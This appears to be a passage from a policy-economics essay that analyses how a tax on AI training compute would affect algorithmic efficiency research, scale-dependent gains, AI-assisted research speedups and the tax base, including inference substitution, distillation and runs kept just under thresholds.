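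The disagreement makes only a modest difference under a moderate tax. Suppose compute makes up half of a developer's research costs. A 50 percent tax on compute raises the cost of doing the same amount of research by 25 percent if researchers can't substitute for compute, and by 19 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58. The gap becomes large only when compute becomes extremely expensive. If its price rose tenfold, the same research would cost 5.5 times as much with no substitution and 1.5 times as much with an elasticity of 2.58.

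The second model, which makes experiments look most essential, measures them by dividing research compute by the compute of the largest training run. If a tax led a developer to shrink both by a third, the number of near-frontier experiments wouldn't change, so under this model research could continue at its old pace. But the developer would be testing ideas for smaller AI models, and methods that suit small models may differ from those that suit large ones.

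A simpler estimate comes from the online forum LessWrong. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

With 80 percent less compute and the same labor, the pace falls by 52 percent. With a third less compute, a more likely response to a 50 percent tax, it falls by 17 percent. The exponents are assumptions, but the formula's elasticity of substitution is 1, which is between the extremes in Whitfill and Wu's paper.

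### Which compute the tax covers

In the developer model, a tax at rate τ multiplies the reward for a given percentage gain in efficiency by (1 + τ)^(1−ε). If experiments use taxed compute, and compute's share of research costs is r, the tax also multiplies the cost of research by (1 + τ)^r. The developer does more efficiency research only if the reward rises by more than the cost, which requires r to be less than 1 − ε.

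The table shows the effect of a 50 percent tax when ε is 0.5. The 33 percent share corresponds to the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes researchers, and the 45 percent share to Greenblatt's formula. The last two rows illustrate research that relies heavily on AI.

| What the tax covers | Taxed share of research costs | Cost of research | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs only | 0% | Unchanged | +14% |
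| All training, including experiments | 33% | +14% | +5% |
| All training, including experiments | 45% | +20% | +1% |
| All compute, with AI doing much of the research | 75% | +36% | −7% |
| All compute, with AI doing all of the research | 100% | +50% | −13% |

So the same tax rate can make algorithms better or worse than they would have been without the tax, depending on whether it also covers experiments. This holds only when ε is below 1. Above 1, the tax discourages efficiency research even if it exempts experiments.

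A compute threshold would be the easiest way to tax final runs while exempting most experiments. With the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, developers could repeat every experiment in Barnett's list without paying the tax, and even the median innovation projected for 2028 would need only a tenth of that amount. Tax officials also wouldn't have to decide whether a run was an experiment or a product. If they did, developers would have an incentive to call everything an experiment. The main exception would be a trial run for a very large model, which could itself exceed the threshold.

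Developers that own their chips could also move some of them from final runs to experiments. Without any change in algorithms, the developer in the example cuts its final training compute by 18 percent. Moving the freed chips to experiments would increase its experiment compute by 54 percent if final runs had taken three-quarters of its compute, but by only 2 percent if they had taken a tenth. Because it is uncertain how OpenAI divides its compute, a tax on final runs could greatly increase its experimentation or hardly affect it.

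Developers couldn't avoid a tax on all training compute this way. It would encourage them to rely more on untaxed inputs, especially researchers' thinking. Researchers might spend longer on theory, design experiments more carefully or stop unpromising ones earlier. Barnett expects similar behavior under a cap, along with a shift toward innovations that take less compute to develop. But experienced researchers are scarce, so some of the extra money spent on them would probably raise salaries instead of funding more research.

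Developers can also save on experiments by copying. Epoch AI notes that laboratories short of compute can replicate leading laboratories' innovations or train on text that rival models produce, instead of developing better methods themselves. Copying would make sense for each company, but it wouldn't produce new algorithms. If a tax led every developer to wait for another to pay for the experiments, algorithmic efficiency could rise more slowly even though they all wanted to save compute.

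### When AI does the research

Human thought is also becoming a smaller part of research. Whitfill and Wu mention that Google DeepMind's AI agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 percent. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models. Those who used the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. The task rewarded shorter running time rather than fewer FLOP, but it was close to the work that a tax is supposed to encourage.

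The best evidence of a broader effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

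The size of the speedup is uncertain. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it has probably made researchers much more than twice as productive, for reasons Cotra (2026) gives in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes both experiments and labor. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, labor has to grow by the square of that speedup, a factor of four to nine. Cotra guesses that the factor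 is now about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) had reached a more modest lower bound in July. Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If the new code was as good as the old, Kwa concluded, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output.

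Tadepalli thinks that METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has more ideas to test, so it has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR found that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but experiment compute could have grown faster. Tadepalli argues that compute's larger role strengthens the case for regulations that restrict research compute. It also means that a tax on experiments could slow AI-assisted research more than METR's 80 percent figure suggests.

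AI agents that do research also use compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for experiments and the inference compute for AI agents as separate inputs to algorithmic improvement. A tax on all compute would make both more expensive. A tax on training compute alone would not cover inference, so AI agents would become cheaper relative to experiments, and a developer could respond by running more of them.

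The last row of the table is the extreme case, in which compute is the only cost of research. Suppose a developer can use one FLOP on research to save two FLOP in training. A tax on all compute raises the value of the saved FLOP and the price of the research FLOP by the same percentage, so the research is exactly as worthwhile as before. But the tax also makes the developer train less, which leaves fewer FLOP to save. In the model, the tax therefore reduces efficiency research at any ε above zero.

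Better algorithms can also reduce the compute needed to run AI systems that do research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as increasing how much research AI can do with each unit of compute and reducing the share of research tasks that only humans can do. If this is right, a tax that exempts research could produce efficiency gains that make further gains easier to find, while a tax on all compute could delay this process. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, which could weaken either effect.

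## Which efficiency gains survive when training runs are smaller

A tax on training compute would change what developers research and also make their final training runs smaller. Run size matters because some algorithms save a larger share of the compute in a large run than in a small one. If most past progress came from such algorithms, developers with smaller runs would gain less from new algorithms and might also find them harder to discover.

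### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually measure an improvement by how much compute the older method needs to match the newer one. If the older method needs three times as much, the newer one has a compute-equivalent gain of 3 and triples algorithmic efficiency, A. A scale-dependent gain changes with the size of the run, so a single value of A can be misleading.

In an early estimate, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

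*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, gives the standard estimate of efficiency gains in language models. Based on 231 models released between 2012 and 2023, it estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a fall of about 2.7-fold a year, which people often round to threefold, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The paper's formula assumes that efficiency grows by a constant percentage each year, whatever the size of the training run.

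### Why the newer estimates disagree

Later estimates are mostly higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 survey of the evidence, Ho found estimates with error ranges running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

The estimates are uncertain partly because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute many models took. They also rest on doubtful statistical assumptions. The 2024 paper treated all developers as having equally good algorithms at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated rate by as much as a factor of nine.

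The estimates also measure different things. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, the initial stage of learning from large amounts of text. Ho's tenfold guess also includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures how quickly the computation needed to run a model falls. Its estimate of about threefold a year probably matches the training estimate by coincidence.

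The fastest rates of efficiency gain are for catching up with a capability that somebody has already reached. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least training compute that had so far reached each level of capability. That amount fell about 60-fold a year on a weighted average across the levels, and 16-fold at the median. But the rates for individual levels range from twofold to almost 30,000-fold, so neither figure is very reliable.

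Catching up is easier partly because a follower can train its model on the output of a better one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's BERT model with about 3 percent of the training compute.

Better data also produces savings, though these might not count as better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) discusses nanochat, a model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that this reduction comes from multiplying a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from using the hardware better and 8 from better data. A tax per FLOP would reward only the improvements in algorithms and data, which together account for a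 factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Byrnes | Matching GPT-2, 2019–2026, FLOP savings only | 1.7-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10-fold (best guess) |
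| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability to reduce the noise. Its estimate of algorithmic progress is higher than the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. However, none of these rates measures how much of the progress would have happened if training runs had stayed the same size.

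### Two changes that account for most of the progress

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reports experiments on that question. The trend in the 2024 paper implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the experiments were meant to identify which inventions produced that gain.

The researchers started with a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss (level of error). Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A better optimizer, for example, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, while the learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5 percent.

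The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but making the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, even after adding published estimates for inventions they couldn't test.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, and compared how quickly each design improved with more compute. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at reaching a fairly high loss and 29 times more efficient at reaching a lower one, which takes a larger run. Extending the trends to the compute of typical 2017 models gives a gain of about 77 times. By contrast, a Transformer without later improvements was less efficient than the modern one by about the same factor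 at every size, so those improvements don't appear to depend on scale.

The other large change was in how developers divided compute between a bigger model and more data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into model size. In 2022, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla paper found that model size and data should grow about equally. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give about 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens under Kaplan's rule, but 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens under Chinchilla's. Switching to Chinchilla's rule saves almost no compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, but reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 18 at 10²⁴.

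The total gain depends on the version of the paper. The table shows the gain over an LSTM at the compute of notable models, which are from 2025 in the first version and from 2023 in the revised one.

| Source of the gain | First version, 2025 compute | Revised version, 2023 compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 846-fold | 352-fold |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | Nearly 10-fold | 3.7-fold |
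| Everything else | About 2.5-fold | About 2.6-fold |
| Total | 21,400-fold | 3,360-fold |

Two extra years of growth in compute explain part of the difference, and the revision explains the rest. The first version put the 2023 total at 6,930-fold, a figure that still appears in the conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues. In both versions, the two scale-dependent changes account for about nine-tenths of the progress, measured in doublings.

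### What happens when compute stays the same

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the 21,400-fold efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025, a doubling about every 7 months, with the gain if every run had used 10¹⁸ FLOP. That gain would have been only 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months, and most of it came from a single invention, the Transformer.

The years covered by the 155-fold gain are uncertain. Gundlach's 2026 post, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gives them as 2012 to 2023, which makes the gain 1.58-fold a year. On those dates, it should be compared with the 2023 totals of 6,930-fold or 3,360-fold. Keeping runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP would then have removed a factor of 22 to 45, which is smaller than the 138 in Forethought's version but still a very large loss.

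These comparisons can make it look as though algorithms improved when only the runs got bigger. If developers had switched to the Transformer in 2017 and then invented nothing else, their advantage over an LSTM would still have grown as they bought more compute, and a researcher using the LSTM as the baseline would have recorded rapid algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that modern models of a fixed design, trained with more compute each year, gain 63 percent a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs and nothing compared with an ordinary Transformer.

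The evidence for scale dependence has a serious weakness. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the conclusions concern runs up to 100,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap between it and the Transformer. Researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers, but few have tried as hard with LSTMs.

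However, the experiments may understate how much efficiency gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture of experts, which DeepSeek relies on, as a twofold gain at any size. Forethought cites two later studies, one that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with compute.

### A small test of the distinction

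Sanderson and colleagues divide inventions into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size. From published results, they estimate that the Transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold gain and sparse attention a 4.8- to 7-fold gain, and they class both as compute-dependent. The gains from their compute-independent examples were smaller, at 1.7-fold for rotary position encoding, which represents the order of tokens, and 1.67-fold for layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a model to steady its training.

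They also trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding these methods to a basic model. A value below 1 in the table means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
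| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of the last two, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restricting hardware can't stop all progress, because some inventions help even in small training runs. This seems right, but their experiment is weak evidence that inventions divide neatly into those that depend on compute and those that don't. The gains they classed as compute-independent shrank as the model grew, and the combined gain almost halved. They tested only two model sizes, which were too close together to show whether the gains would keep shrinking. The gains also came from inventions that are already in use, such as layer normalization, which developers adopted years ago and can't adopt again to save more compute.

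Sanderson and colleagues report a gain of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model, but by their own method it should be at least 1. Sparse attention reached a lower loss than the basic model after the same number of training steps, so it must have matched the basic model in no more steps than the basic model took. The reported gain for multi-query attention has the same problem. Both methods may have started helping at a smaller size than the paper reports.

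### What a moderate tax would do

A moderate tax changes the size of training runs much less than the differences in size these studies compare. In the developer model, if algorithms don't change, a 50 percent tax cuts training compute by 18 percent when ε is 0.5 and by a third when ε is 1. The 21,400-fold and 155-fold gains are for runs that differ in size by a factor of about 100,000.

If the loss is spread evenly over that range, a tenfold cut in compute reduces the efficiency gain by a factor of about 2.7. With the revised total and Gundlach's dates, the factor is 2.1. An 18 percent cut would reduce the gain by 6 to 8 percent, and a cut of a third would reduce it by 12 to 16 percent. Suppose a new design improves on the Transformer in the way the Transformer improved on the LSTM, and gives a tenfold gain at today's scale. A developer whose runs were 18 percent smaller would still get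 a gain of more than ninefold.

For methods that developers already use, even this small loss partly results from the choice of baseline. If a Transformer is trained with 18 percent fewer FLOP, its effective compute falls by 18 percent relative to another Transformer, and the model already includes that loss in C. The loss is larger only relative to an LSTM, which nobody would go back to.

As with experiments, if compute kept growing as fast as before, a tax at a constant rate would only delay training runs of a given size. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that pace, a developer whose runs were 18 percent smaller would reach any given size about six weeks late, and one whose runs were a third smaller would be three months late.

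The tax could still influence which methods developers look for. Scale-dependent methods are worth most to developers planning much larger runs, so a developer that expected the tax to keep rising would have more reason to work on methods that help at any size. Sanderson and colleagues expect a similar shift if growth in compute stalls. A small tax at a constant rate would probably have little effect on which methods developers pursue.

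### Prohibitive taxes and low thresholds

Scale dependence matters much more if the tax shrinks runs by a factor of 100. An ordinary tax is unlikely to do this, because the price of compute would have to rise 100-fold if ε is 1 and 10,000-fold if ε is 0.5. But a tax with a very high rate above a threshold could, because developers might keep every run just below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP and a developer would otherwise have used 10²⁶. On the same assumptions as before, a scale-dependent invention like the Transformer would give about a seventh to a fifth of its full gain. This estimate extends the trend well beyond the range of compute that Gundlach and colleagues studied, so the fraction is only illustrative.

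The tax might hold back capability for longer than the usual estimates suggest. If efficiency at a fixed size rises threefold a year, then in about four years developers will be able to train a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP under a threshold of 10²⁴. At 1.6-fold a year, the rate Gundlach's figures for small runs suggest, it will take almost ten years. Forethought makes a similar argument about a proposed international cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The cap's supporters also want to restrict research because they expect algorithms to improve threefold a year. If much of that improvement came from larger runs, there is less need to restrict the research.

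However, the slower rate comes from runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and progress might be faster at 10²⁴. Forethought suggests that each range of compute may have its own methods to discover, in which case past progress at one size is weak evidence about progress at another. Developers of smaller models could also catch up much faster than either rate by distilling larger models, as long as larger models exist.

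A low tax threshold could also make scale-dependent methods harder to discover. The Transformer was only about six times more efficient than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but more than 100 times more efficient at 10²³. Researchers are less likely to miss the larger gain, even if they implement the method badly. In small runs, they might reject a good new method because the established one has had years of tuning. Exempting small runs from the tax wouldn't solve this problem if researchers need large runs to test the method properly.

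*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme version of the argument, in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute. A developer at that limit gains nothing from further research until it can train a larger model. A tax that held training compute down would then make the research less valuable, even if the developer wanted to save FLOP. The model shows why treating A and C as separate can be a mistake, but in practice inventions such as layer normalization have helped in small runs too.

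Most of this evidence concerns pre-training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its successes, may also depend on scale, because a model that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from. Forethought thinks this is likely but says there is no conclusive evidence. If so, a low threshold could also restrict the kind of training behind much of the recent progress in reasoning.

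### Whether methods found in small runs work in large ones

Developers facing a high tax would do more of their research in small runs, so they would need to know whether the results carry over to larger ones. Some evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Gundlach used the competition's records and an AI system's estimates of each entry's FLOP to work out where the compute savings came from.

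Nearly all of the improvement came from using fewer FLOP. Better use of hardware contributed a factor of only about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026, though the starting software was already highly optimized. Measured from GPT-2 in 2019, efficiency rose about 1.6-fold a year. Competitors made this progress with models far smaller than any that a training-compute tax is likely to target.

Many of the methods also worked in somewhat larger models. A second competition uses a model with about 350 million parameters, and most of its progress came from adopting methods from the competition with the smaller model. The gains also look similar in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, although slightly larger in the small model. A developer that did its research in somewhat smaller runs would therefore probably have little trouble using the results.

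The evidence is weaker for bigger jumps. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun competition, has said that some of its methods are unlikely to work in larger models. Some probably suit only one model size, such as a carefully tuned learning rate. Gundlach's own experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, while the speedrun implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach suspects that part of the gap comes from methods that don't scale or that suit only this benchmark.

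A method that helps small runs can even harm larger ones. Forethought cites a study of data filtering, in which developers remove low-quality text before training. Filtering helped when compute was scarce, but with enough compute it was better to keep all the text. A developer limited to small runs would benefit from filtering, but would need to test it again before training a much larger model.

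## How the tax base responds

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer taxed FLOP. But developers have kept buying more compute as their algorithms improved, so better algorithms don't necessarily reduce tax revenue. Revenue also depends on how easily developers can move computation to places the tax doesn't cover.

### Less compute per model, more compute overall

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by two-thirds a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, so a constant tax per FLOP would raise 1/27 as much revenue from it.

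But developers keep training more capable models. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If a developer's largest run kept growing at that pace, the same charge would raise 125 times as much from its largest run after three years.

The trend may not last. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the largest training runs keep growing faster than total capacity, they will eventually need more chips than exist.

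Revenue also depends on how the legislature defines the rate. Computing speed per dollar has improved by about 1.3-fold a year, so a tax set as a percentage of the price would raise less from each FLOP over time. A charge fixed in cents per FLOP would rise relative to the price. A charge that began at 20 percent of the price would reach 74 percent after five years without any new legislation.

### How customers respond to price

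The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines increased coal use by making steam power cheap enough for many new purposes. Economists call this the Jevons effect. It occurs in the developer model when the demand elasticity, ε, is above 1, in which case better algorithms enlarge the tax base.

Nobody seems to have measured ε for training compute. The closest evidence concerns what people pay to use finished models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many AI companies. Several companies often offer the same open model at different prices, so the researchers could compare their sales without differences in model quality distorting the results.

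A 1 percent higher price was associated with 0.55 percent fewer tokens before accounting for differences between models, and with 1.08 percent fewer when comparing sellers of the same model. The preferred estimate, which also adjusts for lasting differences between sellers, is 1.11 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

Even 1.11 is probably too high for the whole market. Customers can easily switch to a cheaper seller of an identical model, and OpenRouter's software sometimes does this for them, but they can't avoid a price rise that affects every seller. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. They don't rule one out in the long run, because firms may take years to find uses for cheaper AI.

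A large discount in 2026 seems to suggest a stronger response. On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of its model, by about 80 percent and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20 percent (Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026)). A temporary half-price offer on OpenRouter brought the total discount to 90 percent for Luna and 60 percent for Terra. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, which would imply elasticities of about 1.1 and 1.9.

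However, about three-quarters of the market share that the two models gained came from OpenAI's rivals. The models had also launched less than three weeks before the offer began, so their use was probably growing anyway. When the offer ended, both prices doubled, yet over the next six days customers used 38 percent more Luna and Terra tokens per day than during the offer. Since use rose even after prices doubled, the earlier jump is weak evidence that the lower prices attracted customers.

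These figures correspond to η in the earlier formula, which measures how sensitive a developer's customers are to its prices. Suppose again that compute makes up 60 percent of a developer's costs and that other inputs are poor substitutes for it (σ = 0.4). If η is 1.1, ε is 0.82. ε exceeds 1 only if η exceeds 1.4, which seems too high for the whole market in the short run but possible over several years.

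The formula fits training imperfectly because a developer pays for training before it sells any tokens, and the tax may not change what it then charges per token. The developer is more likely to ask whether a larger run would bring in enough extra revenue. Demirer and colleagues offer mixed evidence on whether it would. The price of a model about as good as GPT-4 fell a thousandfold in two years, but the average price customers paid per token hardly changed because they moved to better models. However, most customers still used models well below the best available, so many of them may not pay much extra for a model from a larger training run.

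### Why rising spending doesn't settle the question

Epoch AI argues that algorithmic progress will probably increase spending on compute, for two reasons. First, a better algorithm gets more performance out of a large training run, which makes the run more attractive. Second, cheaper AI can replace other things people pay for, especially human labor. If the elasticity of substitution between AI and those things is above 1, buyers spend a larger share of their money on AI when its price falls.

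Epoch AI's main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during a period of rapid algorithmic progress. It doesn't rely on the comparison with coal, and it notes that greater efficiency usually reduces energy use in modern economies but has often increased total consumption in water markets.

This refutes the claim that better algorithms must reduce spending, but it doesn't show that ε is above 1. Demand was also growing because models could do new things, more people had heard of AI and investors were willing to fund larger runs. In the developer model, these changes increase D, the size of the market.

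The trend is weak evidence about ε, as a rough calculation shows. If algorithms improve threefold a year and computing speed per dollar rises 1.3-fold, a unit of effective compute becomes 3.9 times cheaper each year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, spending on it grows 3.8-fold. The table shows how much the market must have grown each year to produce that growth in spending.

| ε | Annual growth in spending if the market stayed the same size | Market growth needed to match the trend |
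|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5-fold | 7.6-fold |
| 1.0 | None | 3.8-fold |
| 1.5 | 2.0-fold | 1.9-fold |

Every row fits the same spending figures. Without market growth, ε would have to be almost 2 to explain those figures, and the developer model breaks down there. Causation also runs in the other direction, because developers with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms.

Epoch AI notes that spending on computing equipment rose to about 1 percent of American GDP by 2000 as computers became cheaper. It then fell relative to the economy, although computers kept getting cheaper, perhaps because most people who wanted one had one. AI could follow the same pattern if it stopped improving at roughly the level of a good chatbot. Epoch AI expects AI to automate much more human work, in which case demand could keep growing for a long time.

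### Budgets, chip supply and races

A developer's response to the tax may depend more on how much money it can raise than on its customers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that investors are watching closely for returns.

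If investors give a developer a fixed training budget and the developer spends all of it, the developer behaves as though ε were 1. Better algorithms then make its models more capable but don't change its training FLOP or its tax bill.

A tax has a different effect when chips are in short supply. According to the investor's blog post *There's not enough AI*, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and Amazon's chief executive expected to spend $220 billion and still fall short of demand. Suppose the number of chips is fixed for a year, and the government taxes all computation on them. Chip owners already charge as much as they can while keeping every chip in use, so they have to absorb the tax. Developers pay the same total price as before, use the same number of FLOP and have no new reason to use fewer.

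A tax on training alone would raise developers' costs somewhat, because chip owners could rent to inference customers instead. Over time, manufacturers would also build fewer chips if the tax kept reducing their earnings. If a 1 percent change in price changed both supply and demand by half a percent, buyers and sellers would split a small tax about equally. The 50 percent tax in earlier examples would then raise a developer's costs by much less than 50 percent.

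Racing between developers is harder to analyze. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $4 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined effective compute. In the standard economic model of such a contest, each spends $1 billion whatever compute costs, so ε is again 1. But if each would pay almost anything to finish the model it has planned, ε is closer to 0, and better algorithms shrink the base almost one for one. A tax on only one of the developers would probably have a much larger effect, because any compute it gave up would give its rival an advantage.

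### Cutting taxed FLOP without better algorithms

A developer can also do less training and let the finished model do more computation each time someone uses it. The model might write a longer chain of reasoning, for example, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could change the economy, describes the exchange as

equivalent training compute = actual training compute × ι^(1/m),

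where ι is the factor by which inference compute increases. Based on a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, *GATE* puts m between about 1 and 2. This means that a developer can replace a tenfold increase in training with a 10- to 100-fold increase in inference.

Most individual techniques can shift only one or two orders of magnitude of compute between training and inference, and combining techniques can shift a few at most. These figures predate most of the recent progress in reasoning models, so the tradeoff may be different today. Some tasks are also too hard for a small model no matter how long it runs.

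Suppose a developer wants to keep capability constant at the lowest total cost of training a model and running it over its lifetime. If every use of the model needs the same increase in inference, a 50 percent tax on training has the following effects.

| m | Training FLOP | Inference FLOP | All FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −18% | +22% | +2% |
| 2 | −13% | +31% | +2% |

The tax base shrinks by 13 to 18 percent even though the developer hasn't found a better algorithm and its computers do slightly more work than before. A government could easily mistake this decline for induced innovation.

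Distillation can move even more of the computation outside the tax. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter per token, compared with six for training. A 1-trillion-parameter model therefore uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of inference to write 1 trillion tokens. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on that text takes only 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so 94 percent of the computation for the new model is untaxed if the tax covers only training. But somebody still has to train the larger model. Epoch AI describes distillation as mostly a way to give more people access to existing performance, so it would probably reduce the tax paid by followers more than the tax paid by leaders.

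If the tax rewards lower numerical precision, as a tax on the price of computation does, the developer might use less precision and accept a slightly worse model. Counting every operation equally avoids this, but the law would also have to cover integer operations, because a developer that trained a model with integer arithmetic would do very few floating-point operations.

### Runs just under a threshold

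Faivre and Cen warn that thresholds based on training compute or parameter counts invite companies to restructure around them.

The size of this effect depends on whether a run above the threshold pays tax only on the excess or on every FLOP. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, the tax is 50 percent and ε is 0.5. If the tax applies only to the excess, developers that would otherwise have used between 10²⁵ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP stop at 10²⁵, and those with larger plans pay the tax. If it applies to the whole run, even a developer that wanted to use 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is better off stopping at 10²⁵.

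A developer can also split one large run into stages, or have a subsidiary train the first version of a model and another company finish it. To prevent this, the tax would have to apply to the total compute used to train a model, including any earlier models it was built from. Complying could be difficult for companies that adapt someone else's model without knowing how much compute went into it. Faivre and Cen point out that taxing every form of later training could also discourage useful adaptations.

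### Whether a smaller base is a problem

A smaller base is bad for a tax meant to raise money. The government loses the same amount whether a developer finds a better algorithm, moves computation to inference or stops just below a threshold. It can raise the rate, but that makes all three responses more attractive.

A shrinking base can suggest that a corrective tax is working, because fewer FLOP may do less harm. But in the inference example, the base fell by up to 18 percent while total computation rose by 2 percent. If the tax were meant to charge for strain on the power grid, the government would lose revenue and the grid would be slightly worse off.

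If the harm comes from dangerous capability, each FLOP can do three times as much damage once efficiency triples, so the original tax rate becomes too low even if the tax base is growing. A government that watched only its revenue would miss this, because the growth would make the tax look successful.

### Changing the rate or the threshold every year

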